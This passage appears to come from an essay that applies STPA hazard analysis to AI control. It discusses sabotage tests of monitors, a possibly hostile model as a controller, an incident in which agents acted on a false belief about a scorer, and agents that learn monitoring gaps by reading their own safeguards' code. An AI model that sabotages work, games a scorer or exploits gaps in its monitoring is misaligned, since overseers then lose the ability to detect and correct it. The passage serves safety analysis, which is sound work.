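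Still, a hazard analyst can't learn a model's objectives from a diagram of the control structure, though separate tests can supply some of the missing information. Carlucci and colleagues describe tests in which developers instruct an agent to sabotage a code change and see whether the monitors notice. Such a test measures what a hostile agent could do undetected, so the agent's own objectives don't matter. The results would help the analyst estimate c, and the control structure shows which kinds of sabotage could lead to a loss and are therefore worth testing.

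The separate assessment is much less likely to establish that a model isn't hostile. Carlucci and colleagues consider tests of what models are inclined to do too immature to provide reliable inputs for numerical risk estimates. There is no historical rate to use either, since no catastrophic loss of control has happened. Waiting for a clear answer about the model's objectives would take an STPA team a long time, so the team has to proceed without knowing whether the model is hostile. It can do that if its analysis can include a hostile controller.

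Another possibility is to use game theory, which models how attackers and defenders respond to each other. Laracy, in *A systems-theoretic security model for large scale, complex systems*, an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, objects that such models borrow assumptions from rational-expectations economics that don't apply to security threats. Rational-expectations economics assumes, roughly, that people's beliefs about how a system works are right on average.

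The attack on Hugging Face supports Laracy's objection. A game-theoretic model in which the agents had accurate beliefs would probably have predicted that they would submit the answers they already had and stop. A game theorist could add the agents' false belief about the scorer, but would first have to know about it.

If specialists assess the model separately, their findings have to reach the people who control it. Before the Germanwings crash, a physician assessed the co-pilot separately from the airline's operations and found the problem, but the finding never reached the airline. The simplest precaution is to draw the assessors in the control structure and ask the usual questions about what they send. They might withhold a finding, send a wrong one, or send it after the model is in use. A company might also keep relying on a good result after it has upgraded the model.

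The analyst should also ask who must not receive the findings. Carlucci and colleagues describe a developer that knows of gaps in its monitoring and doesn't disclose them to the model it monitors. Yet the developer's agents can read the documentation and code of their own safeguards, so an agent might learn about the gaps that way. This would be harmless or even helpful if the agent made only honest mistakes, so an analyst who considered only honest mistakes would have no reason to object.
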